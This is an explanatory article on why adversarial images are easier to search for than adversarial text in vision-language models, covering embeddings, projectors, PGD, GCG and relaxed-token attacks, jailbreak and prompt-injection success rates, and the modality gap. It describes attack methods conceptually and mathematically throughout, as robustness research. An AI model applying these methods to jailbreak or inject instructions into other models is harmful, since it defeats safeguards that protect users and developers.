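# From adversarial text to adversarial images: the gap between token sequences and pixel arrays

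## How does a model take in a sentence, and how does it take in a picture?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes text and images as input and answers in text. Chatbots that can describe a photograph or read a chart are examples. Each contains a language model, which works on sequences of vectors (ordered lists of numbers), and components that first convert words and pictures into these vectors. An adversarial input is one designed to make a network misbehave. An attacker can give a vision-language model such an input as text (a text attack) or as pixels (an image attack). Text and images are converted into vectors quite differently, and a trick that works with one often has no ready counterpart for the other.

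### From characters to vectors

A program called the tokenizer first cuts a sentence into tokens, which are items from a vocabulary that the developers fixed before training. It usually keeps a common word as a single token and splits a rare one into pieces, so "The dog is asleep." might become five tokens: "The", " dog", " is", " asleep" and the full stop (the leading spaces are part of the tokens). Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a vocabulary size of 262,000 entries for Gemma 4, a family of models whose weights anyone can download.

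Every token in the model's vocabulary has a number, which selects one row of a large table called the embedding matrix. That row is the token's embedding, the vector that represents it in the model. In the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, an open model family from Alibaba, each vector has 4,096 numbers, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026). The lookup ignores context. If " dog" is token 5,000, for example, the model uses row 5,000 wherever " dog" appears, whether the sentence is about a pet or a hot dog, and only the later layers distinguish the two meanings.

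Whatever an attacker types, the language model receives only rows from its embedding table. With a vocabulary of size $|\mathcal{V}|$, there are $|\mathcal{V}|^m$ possible sequences of $m$ tokens. The vector halfway between the rows for " dog" and " cat" is valid, but no text produces it.

### From pixels to vectors

A small picture of the sleeping dog, 96 by 192 pixels, consists of 55,296 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Google DeepMind gives a worked example with a picture of this size. The software cuts the picture into 72 square patches, 16 pixels on a side. A vision encoder, itself a neural network, turns each patch into an embedding. Its layers let patches exchange information, so the vector for the dog's ear also depends on the rest of the picture. The model then merges neighbouring vectors in three-by-three blocks,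 which leaves eight vectors. Engineers often call these "visual tokens" or "soft tokens", although they correspond to no entry in any vocabulary.

A model's designers choose how many vectors a picture becomes. Gemma 4 offers upper limits between 70 and 1,120. PandaGPT, a research model from 2023, turned a whole picture into one vector, the same size as the vector its language model used for a single token (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, 2023).

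A vision encoder's output usually has the wrong length and the wrong coordinates for the language model. A projector, a trained layer or small stack of layers, maps it into the language model's embedding space. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole path like this:

$$V = E_\phi(x), \qquad Z = P_\theta(V), \qquad p(a \mid x, q) = f_\psi\big(a \mid [\,Z;\ \mathrm{emb}(q)\,]\big)$$

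Here $x$ is the picture, $E_\phi$ the vision encoder, $P_\theta$ the projector, $q$ the user's question, $\mathrm{emb}$ the table lookup and $f_\psi$ the language model, which assigns a probability to each possible answer $a$. The square brackets concatenate the picture's vectors and the question's embeddings into one sequence. The language model then processes the picture's vectors as if they were token embeddings.

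A surprisingly small projector is enough for this. Lee and colleagues joined a vision encoder of about 400 million parameters to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model of 743 billion parameters, and trained only the 50-million-parameter projector between them. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about figures and diagrams from many academic subjects, the combination scored 56.8%, against 42.3% without the images. They also fitted a simple classifier to the projector's output, and it distinguished the main object from its background with an AUC of 0.96 (1 is perfect). The language model's 78 layers improved on that by at most 0.03. In this system, at least, the vectors carry most of the information about where the dog is lying before the language model processes them.

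The most important difference for attacks is that the image side has no embedding table. The encoder and projector are continuous functions, so brightening one patch by a single level shifts the vectors in $Z$ slightly, and a different small change shifts them in a different direction. An image embedding can therefore fall almost anywhere that the encoder and projector can reach. The set of possible pictures is finite too, because pixel values are whole numbers, but it is so large that the limit hardly constrains an attacker. Eight tokens from Gemma 4's vocabulary allow about $10^{43}$ sequences, while the number of possible pictures of 96 by 192 pixels has more than 133,000 digits.

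The image encoder can reach only part of the embedding space, and image vectors tend to lie away from the word embeddings, a separation known as the modality gap. In GLM-5.2 with its projector, Lee and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of only 0.02 between the average image vector and the average text vector at the input, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

### Adapter-based and early-fusion models

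A model is adapter-based if its makers used a projector to join an existing vision encoder to an existing language model. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) describe this as the common way to build open models at the time. LLaVA, probably the best known, used one linear layer to connect CLIP, OpenAI's image encoder, to the chatbot Vicuna. MiniGPT-4 used a larger module to connect a similar encoder to Vicuna, and its makers kept both the encoder and Vicuna frozen. Carlini and colleagues attacked both models, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues also attacked LLaVA.

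The alternative is to train one network from the start on text and images in a shared sequence. In an early-fusion model, in the narrow sense used here, images also become discrete tokens. An image tokenizer replaces each piece of the picture with an entry from a finite codebook, so the model receives the picture as a sequence of entry numbers, much as it receives a sentence. Chameleon (2024) is the standard example.

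The literature uses "early fusion" much more loosely, so a model's description can be misleading. The model card *Qwen3.5 397B A17B* lists "early fusion training on multimodal tokens" among the model's highlights, yet Qwen3.5 still has a vision encoder. *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing with Structured and Native Multimodal Qwen* (2026) describes a merging layer that maps the encoder's features into the language space, which is what a projector does. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) likewise uses "early" to describe when images enter training. The model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, consists of an encoder, a projector and a language model. By contrast, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, define an early-fusion model as one without an image encoder.

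Current models still usually pair an encoder with a projector. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, call encoder-based designs the dominant paradigm among models that answer in text. Kimi K3, the successor to K2.5, keeps a vision encoder of 401 million parameters according to its model card, *Kimi K3*, and the configuration that SemiAnalysis lists for it includes a projector. Most sizes of Gemma 4 have an encoder that Google kept frozen during pretraining. Training has changed since 2023, and developers now commonly update the encoder and the language model together. Kimi Team did so on roughly 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. Joint training may well alter how image vectors relate to word embeddings, but the encoders in all these models still turn pixels into continuous vectors.

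Some current models use discrete image tokens. An and colleagues list LongCat-Next (2026), Emu3.5 (2025) and several smaller models as examples, nearly all of which can produce images or sound as well as text. For models that only answer in text, developers have mostly stayed with continuous vectors to avoid losing information through quantisation.

Some recent work moves away from separate encoders. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models and found no inherent advantage for designs that join pretrained parts. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) compares adding images late in training with mixing them in from the beginning. Late addition gave better vision performance, but its lead shrank roughly with the square root of model size, so a model four times as large would keep half the lead. The drop in text performance stayed about constant. These results strengthen the case for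 early mixing as models grow. This doesn't require discrete image tokens. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no vision encoder, and a single matrix multiplication turns raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels into continuous vectors in the embedding space.

All of this concerns models with published designs. An and colleagues included only models whose architecture they could verify in their table, and no Claude, GPT or Gemini model appears there. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that OpenAI had not disclosed how GPT-4 handled images. Anyone who applies a result from open models to the leading closed ones usually has to assume that the designs are similar.

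### Who attacks, and what counts as success

In a jailbreak, the user controls the entire message and tries to get something from the model that its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is an attack on the user by a third party, who plants instructions in content that the user, or a program working for the user, gives to the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of a photograph attached to a job application. They note that even a chatbot without internet access is exposed, because people paste in pictures they have found elsewhere. In one of their demonstrations, an altered picture made LLaVA talk like a pirate.

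The two situations put different demands on the attack. A jailbreaker has no need to hide anything and can upload a square of coloured static if static works. A picture for prompt injection has to look ordinary enough that someone will pass it on. Researchers express this through a perturbation budget, $\epsilon$. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) set out the general form in their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*. For an image attack with a chosen target answer $y^*$ it comes to

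$$\min_{\delta}\ L\big(F(x+\delta,\ q),\ y^*\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $F$ is the whole model, $\delta$ is the change to the picture, $L$ measures how far the model's output is from the target, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Authors usually write the budget as a fraction of 255. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, a colour value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128, which most people would not notice.

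Text has no natural equivalent of this budget. Carlini and colleagues limited the length of their text attacks to 30 tokens. For images, they started from random noise and set $\epsilon$ arbitrarily large. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imposed no bound either, so neither image result shows what an attacker could do with an invisible change.

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change to each input number would alter the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, so must either query the model many times or develop the attack on another model and hope it also works on the target. Jain and colleagues tabulated 65 peer-reviewed works on multimodal models, of which 36 assumed black-box access and 16 white-box access, with the rest in between or mixed. Of the 65 works, 58 involved images or video.

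The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attack produces the intended behaviour. It depends on what the judge counts as producing that behaviour. Carlini and colleagues counted a success whenever a chosen rude word appeared anywhere in the answer. They then read through a sample and found a handful of answers in which the model used the word and immediately retracted it, which a stricter judge would have scored as failures. Success rates from papers with different judges, test requests or budgets are not directly comparable, and a gap of a few points between two of them means very little.

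### Transfer across prompts, models and modalities

An attack transfers if it works somewhere other than where its maker built it. Researchers use "transfer" to mean at least three different things.

Suppose an attacker has adjusted the dog photograph so that a model answers like a pirate when asked "Can you describe this image?" Someone else then uploads the photograph and asks what breed the dog is. If the model still answers like a pirate, the attack has transferred across prompts. Prompt injection depends on this transfer because the attacker does not know what the user will ask. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore used queries from a plausible set in place of the unknown question.

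An attack has transferred across models if the same file also produces pirate talk from a model the attacker didn't use to make it. How much this shows depends on how different the second model is. Lee and colleagues put the same frozen vision encoder in front of Qwen3 in four sizes, GLM-5.2 and Nemotron-3-Ultra. A photograph that worked on all six would have worked across six language models but only one encoder, which is a weaker result than success on a model with an unrelated encoder.

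Transfer across modalities means that the effect survives a change of input type. Suppose an odd string of words, typed into the chat, makes a model answer in rhyme. Someone then uploads a photograph of a sign with the same string printed on it, and the model rhymes again. We still wouldn't know whether a second model would rhyme, just as the dog photograph could work for every question on one model and have no effect on another.

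## Why is it easier to search over pixels than over words?

Building an adversarial input is a search problem. Suppose an attacker wants a model to answer "turtle" when asked for the sum of 1 and 2. The attacker looks for an input that makes the loss $L$ small, where $L$ is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to "turtle". With white-box access, one backward pass through the network gives the gradient of $L$ with respect to every input number. The attacker can use this gradient almost directly to change an image, but can't use most of the information in it to change a sentence.

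### Following the gradient in a picture

If the gradient shows that a higher red value in one pixel would lower the loss, the attacker changes that value from 120 to 121 and still has a valid picture. The same goes for every other value in the picture, and the attacker can change them all at once. For small changes $\delta_i$, with $g_i$ the gradient for value $i$,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

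If no value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the best choice under this approximation is to move every value by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the loss. The loss then falls by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$.

Pictures are so easy to attack because the effects of many small changes add up. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for vision encoders, has 150,528 values. Suppose changing a typical value by one level lowers the loss by 0.0001. Changing all of them by one level would then lower it by about 15, which multiplies the probability of "turtle" by roughly three million, and nobody would see the difference. The real drop would be smaller, because adding the effects is an approximation that only holds close to the starting point.

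For that reason most attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard image attack. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, trace it back to a one-step method that moves every pixel along the sign of its gradient. For an attacker with a chosen target answer, each step is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t))\big)$$

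where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection that gives the method its name. It takes any value that has left the perturbation budget back to the nearest permitted one. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, a value that started at 120 and has reached 130 goes back to 128. Attackers often begin from a random point inside the budget, so that repeated runs don't all get stuck in the same place.

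Image files store whole numbers, so when the attacker saves the final picture, a value of 120.4 becomes 120. This rounding changes each value by at most half a level, which is small compared with the budget of eight levels, so the saved picture stays very close to the one the search found.

### Following the gradient in a sentence

The attacker can compute a gradient for the embedding of " dog" as easily as for a pixel, but a small step away from that embedding gives a vector that no text produces. The nearest token is still " dog", so rounding to it undoes the step. Larger steps don't help much either. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) note in *Efficient LLM-Jailbreaking by Introducing Visual Modality* that freely optimised embeddings typically correspond to no token. Rounding them at the end can move them a long way, and the attack may then stop working.

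Attackers who want real text therefore have to choose among whole tokens, and the gradient can still help them choose. The best-known method is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. It represents the token at each position as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. The gradient with respect to this list contains an estimate for every possible replacement. If position $i$ now holds token $u$, with embedding $e_u$, then replacing it with token $v$ should change the loss by about

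$$\Delta L \approx (e_v - e_u)\cdot \nabla_{e_i} L$$

With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about a million single swaps, and one backward pass ranks them all.

The ranking is rough because it extends the slope of the loss at " dog" in a straight line all the way to " turtle", although the loss surface may curve many times in between. A pixel attack makes the same kind of linear estimate but moves only a short distance before recomputing the slope. GCG can't take a short step, so it uses the ranking as a shortlist. It draws a batch of candidates from the most promising swaps, runs the model on each to get the true loss, keeps the best one and starts again.

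Each round changes a single token and requires a whole batch of model runs. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacks of this kind typically need more than 100,000 calls to the model. These attacks can also miss good solutions. If two swaps lower the loss together but each raises it alone, a method that accepts one improvement at a time may never find the pair.

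### A test with a guaranteed solution

In 2023, shortly before GCG appeared, Carlini and colleagues measured how badly text search could fail. They used the two strongest text attacks they knew, ARCA and GBDA. ARCA swaps tokens one position at a time, while GBDA replaces tokens with probability distributions so that ordinary gradient descent can optimize them.

In the first test, ARCA and GBDA had to make three models produce a rude word in the middle of an innocent conversation. When the adversarial tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-2, an old model with no chat or safety training, 61% on a chat version of LLaMA, and 8% on Vicuna, which had alignment training. GBDA's success rates on the same models were 16%, 10% and 1%. The setting was harder than in earlier work on these methods because the chat software inserts a marker that the attacker cannot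 change between the attacker's text and the model's reply.

The 8% could mean either that Vicuna is hard to attack or that ARCA is a weak search method. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions. They took a prompt with a predictable next word, such as "Barack", which the model almost always continues with "Obama". They then tried up to a million short token sequences in front of it, sampling at random when there were too many to try them all, and recorded what the model produced. For instance, putting "The first name [" in front makes a closing bracket the likely next token. They set the rarest of these outputs as the target. Brute force had already found a sequence that produced it, so a perfect search would score 100%.

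The attacker controlled between 2 and 20 tokens, depending on the test. Because the numbers came out so low, Carlini and colleagues repeated the tests with more tokens than the known solution needed:

| Tokens allowed | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

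The better method therefore missed a solution that was known to exist in nearly nine out of ten cases. The brute-force stage took a lot of computation, and all of these tests used GPT-2. Carlini and colleagues expected aligned models to be even harder to attack. That seems reasonable given the 84% and 8% above, though nobody could run the same check on those models.

When a search with this success rate fails, it provides very weak evidence that no adversarial text exists. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an adversarial text exists for some model. If ARCA finds an existing solution 11.1% of the time, a failed run raises the probability that no such text exists from 50% to just 53%. Although a successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable, a failed one is informative only if the method usually finds adversarial text when it exists.

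For the image attack, Carlini and colleagues connected every stage of a vision-language model into one differentiable program, from the pixels to the output token scores, and used projected gradient descent to alter the image. The attack succeeded every time on all the adapter-based models they tried: LLaVA, two versions of MiniGPT-4 and LLaMA Adapter. They set no limit on how much the image could change, but small changes were enough. LLaVA was the easiest to attack. They call it ten times more vulnerable than the others, but the average changes they report (0.86 for LLaVA, 2.51 to 3.91 for the rest) differ by a factor of only about 3 to 4.5.

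This 100% isn't comparable with the 11.1%, because the image attacks were never run on the guaranteed-solution tests. The rude-word task allows a fairer comparison, since Carlini and colleagues used the same collection of phrases and conversations for the text and image attacks. Text attacks on Vicuna worked at most 8% of the time, while image attacks worked every time on MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, which are built around Vicuna. The language models still weren't all identical, because LLaVA's copy of Vicuna had been trained further.

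Carlini and colleagues conjectured from this that a better text search might make aligned models misbehave too. The image results support the conjecture only partly. They prove that some vectors at the language model's input produce the bad output, but those vectors need not be near any row of the embedding table. The failed tests on GPT-2 are stronger evidence because they show directly that the available methods missed text that works.

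### Text search since 2023

Evidence soon supported the conjecture. When Geisler and colleagues tested GCG on a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna in early 2024, it reached an attack success rate of 83% within a minute per prompt. They judged success by checking the answer for certain phrases and used a different task, so the rise from 8% is only a rough guide. Still, the model was clearly not robust to adversarial text.

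Their own contribution was to bring projected gradient descent to text by relaxing the tokens, so that a position can hold a mixture of tokens during the search instead of a single one. With a vocabulary of just " dog", " cat" and " turtle", a position might hold the mixture (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the model would receive the average of the three embeddings with those weights. Because the weights are continuous, the attacker can follow the gradient and update all positions together.

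A gradient step might turn this mixture into (0.7, 0.4, −0.2), which is no longer a valid set of proportions. The projection finds the closest valid mixture, here (0.65, 0.35, 0). This removes " turtle" completely, and with a real vocabulary the projection removes most tokens in the same way. In one example, the method narrowed a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens to about ten per position.

The attacker still needs a single token at each position, but the search may settle on a mixture that works well only until it is rounded. Geisler and colleagues therefore add another projection that pushes each mixture towards putting all its weight on one token. They measure the spread of a mixture $p$ by $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, which is 0 for a pure token and 0.455 for (0.65, 0.35, 0), and the projection forces it below a limit. After every step, the method also rounds each position to its heaviest token,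 computes the true loss of the resulting text and keeps the best text so far.

GBDA relaxed tokens too, and it had done poorly in both studies. Geisler and colleagues say this is because GBDA draws samples that look almost like single tokens, but nothing in the method stops the underlying distribution from staying spread over many tokens. In the same one-minute test, their own method reached 87%, against 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. With 100 prompts, the four-point difference between the top two means little. The main gain was speed. Their method was up to ten times as fast as GCG, although they ran 25 prompts in parallel and reported the average time per prompt.

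Even a successful rounding can cause a problem that pixels don't have. The search works on token numbers, but a user types characters. If the search picks " as" followed by "leep", the resulting text is " asleep", which the tokenizer may well read as one token with a completely different embedding. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), which reuses the same relaxation, therefore turns each rounded candidate into text and tokenises it again.

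Zeng, Ye and colleagues (2026) have since applied relaxation to vision-language models. In *GhostPrompt*, they used it to find a piece of text that steers a model's answer whichever picture comes with it. The search alternates between improving the text and altering the picture to make the text as ineffective as possible. They report success rates more than 30% above earlier methods, using about 30% of the computing time, but they tested models such as MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA that were already several years old.

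Niu and colleagues used images to find adversarial text. They attached a vision encoder to a language model, searched over pixels, and looked up the tokens nearest to the projector's output vectors. This was more efficient than searching for text directly. They argue that the encoder keeps these vectors close to real tokens because it was trained to match images with captions. That seems inconsistent with the modality gap, and the method also samples from several nearby tokens at each position, which would hardly be necessary if the match were close. Still, their result suggests that part of the difficulty with text comes from how the search is done, since usable text did exist.

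By 2026 GCG had more than 30 successors. Some swap tokens, some relax them into continuous values, and others use no gradients. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI agents a library of these methods and a fixed computing budget and asked them to write better ones. In one test, similar to the guaranteed-solution tests of 2023, the search controls 15 tokens and must make a model produce 10 random ones. A solution should exist, since the 15 tokens have room for the target and a short instruction to repeat it. Only one agent, running GPT-5.5, found this trick. The best algorithm from a run with Claude Opus 4.6 still reached a loss ten times lower than the best older method, even after the older methods' settings were tuned automatically.

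The new algorithms also did better on a realistic task. Against a 70-billion-parameter open model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection, the best one succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the best tuned older method succeeded on 82%. Most of the progress came from recombining parts of existing attacks, and new ideas were rare. This suggests that the older methods could have been made considerably stronger. Anyone who judged a model safe because it resisted GCG alone would have repeated the mistake made in 2023 with weaker attacks.

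These results narrow the gap between text and image attacks but don't remove its cause. Geisler and colleagues note that finding real tokens remains much harder than finding relaxed ones. A later section compares GCG with image attacks on the same model.

### How much can one vector control?

Besides allowing a smoother search, pictures may help an attacker because a vector that can take almost any value might give more control than a token. Fort (2025) measured this on language models, without any images, in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, which first appeared in 2023 as *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*.

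Fort directly changed the vectors of the first few tokens just after the embedding lookup, which is roughly where a projector inserts the vectors of an image. With the prompt "A simple math problem: 1 + 2 =", changing 25 of the 1,024 numbers in the vector for "A" made the model answer "turtle", and changing all 1,024 made it output 40 tokens of a poem.

For the systematic experiments Fort used random tokens as targets and asked how long a target could be before the attack failed. The answer fits a straight line:

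$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

Here $a$ is the number of token positions whose vectors the attacker controls, $t_{\max}$ is the length of output they can dictate, and $\kappa$, the attack multiplier, is a constant for each model. On Pythia-1.4B, an open research model, controlling one position let the attacker dictate about 124 output tokens, two positions 262, four 511 and eight 910.

To explain the line, Fort counts bits. A vector of $d$ numbers at $p$ bits each gives the attacker $dp$ bits per position. Dictating one token from a vocabulary of size $|\mathcal{V}|$ takes $\log_2|\mathcal{V}|$ bits. If it takes $\chi$ bits of input to control one bit of output, then

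$$a\,d\,p = \chi\, t_{\max} \log_2|\mathcal{V}| \qquad\text{so}\qquad \kappa = \frac{dp}{\chi \log_2|\mathcal{V}|}$$

Fort calls $\chi$ the attack resistance. For the smallest model, Pythia-70M, $d$ is 512 and $p$ is 16, so each position has 8,192 bits. The measured $\kappa$ is 24.2 and each output token takes about 15.6 bits, so $\chi$ is 8,192 / (24.2 × 15.6), or 21.7. The paper gives the number of possible values for such a vector as $2^{2048}$, but the correct figure is $2^{8192}$. The slip doesn't affect the results, because the tabulated values of $\chi$ agree with 8,192.

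In the paper's table, $\chi$ ranges from 15.0 to 49.0, though the abstract describes it as remarkably stable, between about 16 and 25 across model families. The five Pythia models range from 15.0 to 25.0, but a small model trained on children's stories has 28.9, and Microsoft's Phi-1.5 and Phi-1 have 26.8 and 49.0. The theory also predicts that $\kappa$ grows in proportion to vector length, but the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia has longer vectors than the 1.4-billion one and a lower $\kappa$ (105 against 128). The range of $\chi$ is still fairly narrow for models that differ almost a hundredfold in size, but it supports a rule of thumb more than a law.

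On Pythia-70M, Fort also tried to control the output by replacing tokens. Forcing one output token took 11.7 input tokens on average, forcing two took 16.7 and forcing four took 33.4. Fort summarises this as roughly 8 attack tokens for each output token, which fits the longer targets better than the single one. When the attack could change the vectors directly, changing 1/24 of one token's vector was enough to force one output token. Changing vectors is therefore about 200 times as powerful per position as replacing tokens.

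Much of the factor of 200 arises because a vector contains more bits than a token. Tokens are more efficient per bit, needing about 8 input bits for each output bit, compared with 22 for vectors. Fort attributes this to the model having been trained on tokens and never on arbitrary vectors. Another reason to treat the 8 as an upper limit is that Fort chose the tokens one position at a time, trying the whole vocabulary at each position, and never revised an earlier choice. A better search might have needed fewer tokens.

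In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much text a language model can reproduce from a single vector. They kept the model fixed and optimised one input vector for each text. With Llama-3.1-8B, they reached 1,568 tokens for ordinary text and 792 for random words, which the model cannot guess from context. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors.

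They counted a text as reproduced if the model got 99% of its tokens right when given the correct text before each one. This standard is too generous. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) show in *Progressive Cramming* that the remaining errors tend to fall on the first or second token, and an error that early ruins everything after it once the model has to continue from its own output. When Tarasov and colleagues required perfect reproduction, they still got an average of 1,438 tokens from one vector on the same model. Fort's figures are even more generous, because Fort also scored each target token with the correct earlier ones in place, and $t_{\max}$ is the length at which only half of the tokens come out right. The attack multipliers therefore overstate how much text an attacker could dictate exactly.

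Tarasov and colleagues also found that such a vector doesn't hold the text in a form the model can use. When they put one before ordinary questions, the model's answers got worse even with the original text still in the context, and when the model had to write its answers freely, it failed almost completely. They call this kind of control brittle steering. The brittleness hardly matters to an attacker who wants one fixed output, but it matters a lot to one who wants the model to otherwise behave normally.

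### Counting the bits in a picture

A picture has far more raw capacity than a short text. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits, so twenty tokens carry about 312. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values of 8 bits each, or about 1.2 million bits, which is roughly 3,900 times as many.

An attacker can use only a small part of the space of possible images. With a perturbation budget of $\epsilon = 8/255$, each value has 17 possible settings instead of 256 (fewer near pure black or white), which leaves about 4.1 bits per value and about 615,000 bits for the whole image. That is about half the original number of bits, even though the attacker can now choose only faint variations on a single photograph. Bits are a poor measure of this restriction because a change from 120 to 121 counts as much as a change from black to white.

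Rounding and processing reduce the usable information further. If a website resizes or compresses pictures, many that differed by one level in some pixels become the same file. Similarly, a trained language model doesn't make full use of all 16 bits of each number in its vectors, which Fort suggests is one reason their effective precision is lower than the nominal one. For a Llama model with 2,048 numbers per vector, one vector can in theory store at most about 1,931 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues measured a gain of 426 correct tokens on books and 295 on random words, or 22% and 15% of that limit.

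The vision encoder can be the tightest limit on how much of an image's information reaches the language model. If PandaGPT's single vector for a picture had 4,096 16-bit numbers, it could carry at most 65,536 bits, about 5% of what the pixels contain. By Fort's range for $\chi$, that would still be enough to control between 86 and 280 output tokens, while twenty tokens of text, at eight per output token, would control two or three. The estimate for the picture is generous, because Fort could set each vector to any value, while an image attacker can use only the vectors that the encoder and projector can produce. Encoders are trained to give similar vectors to different photographs of the same dog, so an image attacker may be unable to reach many of the directions open to Fort, though none of these studies measured how many.

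Capacity also doesn't explain why pixels are easier to search. A text of about 77,000 tokens carries as many bits as the picture, and many current models accept inputs that long. An attacker who used all those tokens would still have to choose and test whole tokens, because a token can't be changed slightly. In the tests on GPT-2, ARCA still failed on more than two thirds of the cases when the attacker had ten times as many tokens, and so ten times as many bits.

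## Why not make a picture whose representation equals that of a sentence?

Suppose someone has a text that makes a model talk like a pirate and wants a picture with the same effect. The language model receives only vectors, so the most direct plan is to search for a picture $x$ whose vectors equal the embeddings of the text $w$:

$$P_\theta(E_\phi(x)) = \mathrm{emb}(w)$$

If a picture had the same representation as a sentence, the language model would receive the same input from either, and the picture would work for every question for which the text works. The attacker could leave the language model out of the search, since matching the representations involves only the encoder, the projector and the embedding table. Every adversarial text would then have a matching image. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call such a match a collision and list it among the approaches that failed.

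### Two different embedding spaces

People often say that pictures and text share an embedding space, but they may mean either of two spaces.

LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP, which has two encoders, one for pictures and one for captions. Each turns its whole input into a single vector of length 1 in a shared space, called the joint image-text space. OpenAI trained the pair so that a picture's vector lies closer to the vector of its own caption than to those of other captions.

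The other space is the language model's word-embedding space. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder. A user's words go through Vicuna's embedding table, which was not used in CLIP's training.

Mixing up the two spaces makes the literature look contradictory. Bagdasaryan and colleagues first explain that developers train encoders to put a picture close to its description, which is true of CLIP's two encoders. They later say that the image encoder and the text embedding "were not trained to produce similar representations", which is true of CLIP's image encoder and the language model's embedding table.

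### The modality gap

Even in the joint space, pictures and captions don't mix. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the modality gap its name and measured it as the difference between the average picture vector and the average caption vector:

$$\vec{\Delta}_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

For CLIP, with 5,000 captioned photographs, this difference has length 0.82. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart.

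An invented example in three dimensions shows how a model can match pictures to captions despite a gap:

| | Picture | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0.8, 0, −0.6) |
| Turtle | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.8, −0.6) |

The first two coordinates encode the animal, and the third only separates pictures from captions. The gap is (0, 0, 1.2), somewhat wider than CLIP's. The dog picture is closer to the turtle picture (cosine similarity 0.36) than to its own caption (0.28). But its similarity to the turtle caption is −0.36, so a model that compares the picture only with captions still picks the right one.

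CLIP's training rewards exactly this comparison. For picture $i$ the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, ended up at 1/100 in CLIP. In the example the right caption leads by 0.64, which becomes 64 after division by $\tau$, so the loss is about $e^{-64}$. Removing the third coordinate and rescaling the vectors to length 1 would lower it to about $e^{-100}$, but a loss of $e^{-64}$ already leaves practically no gradient to follow. At a temperature of 1 the same change would lower the loss from 0.42 to 0.31, a real incentive. This fits what Liang and colleagues found when they trained CLIP further at six temperatures: the highest ones shrank or closed the gap, and low ones didn't.

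Liang and colleagues trace the gap's origin to the state of the encoders before training. A network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In one such network, pairs of embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Different random weights give different cones, even for the same data, so a model with two encoders starts out with two separate clusters. When Liang and colleagues trained a small CLIP from scratch, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. When they first rotated the text embeddings to reduce the initial gap to 0.04, training widened it to 0.75. Both the starting point and the loss therefore contribute to the gap.

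Researchers still disagree about the details. Liang and colleagues found that pushing CLIP's two clusters together raised the loss, and their simulations suggest that this happens because some pictures lie closer to the wrong caption. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, point out that perfect overlap would give the lowest loss. They prove that training from two tight, distant clusters first flattens each cluster along the direction of the gap and then, under some further assumptions, has no gradient left in that direction. The result looks like the example above, with the same gap vector for every pair. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap to contrastive training itself, because a gap appeared even after the experimenters had removed the other suspected causes.

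### Aiming at word embeddings

To have the same representation as a typed sentence, an image must match it in the word-embedding space, but the image encoder and the embedding table never shared a training objective. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give this as the main reason attempts to make such an image failed.

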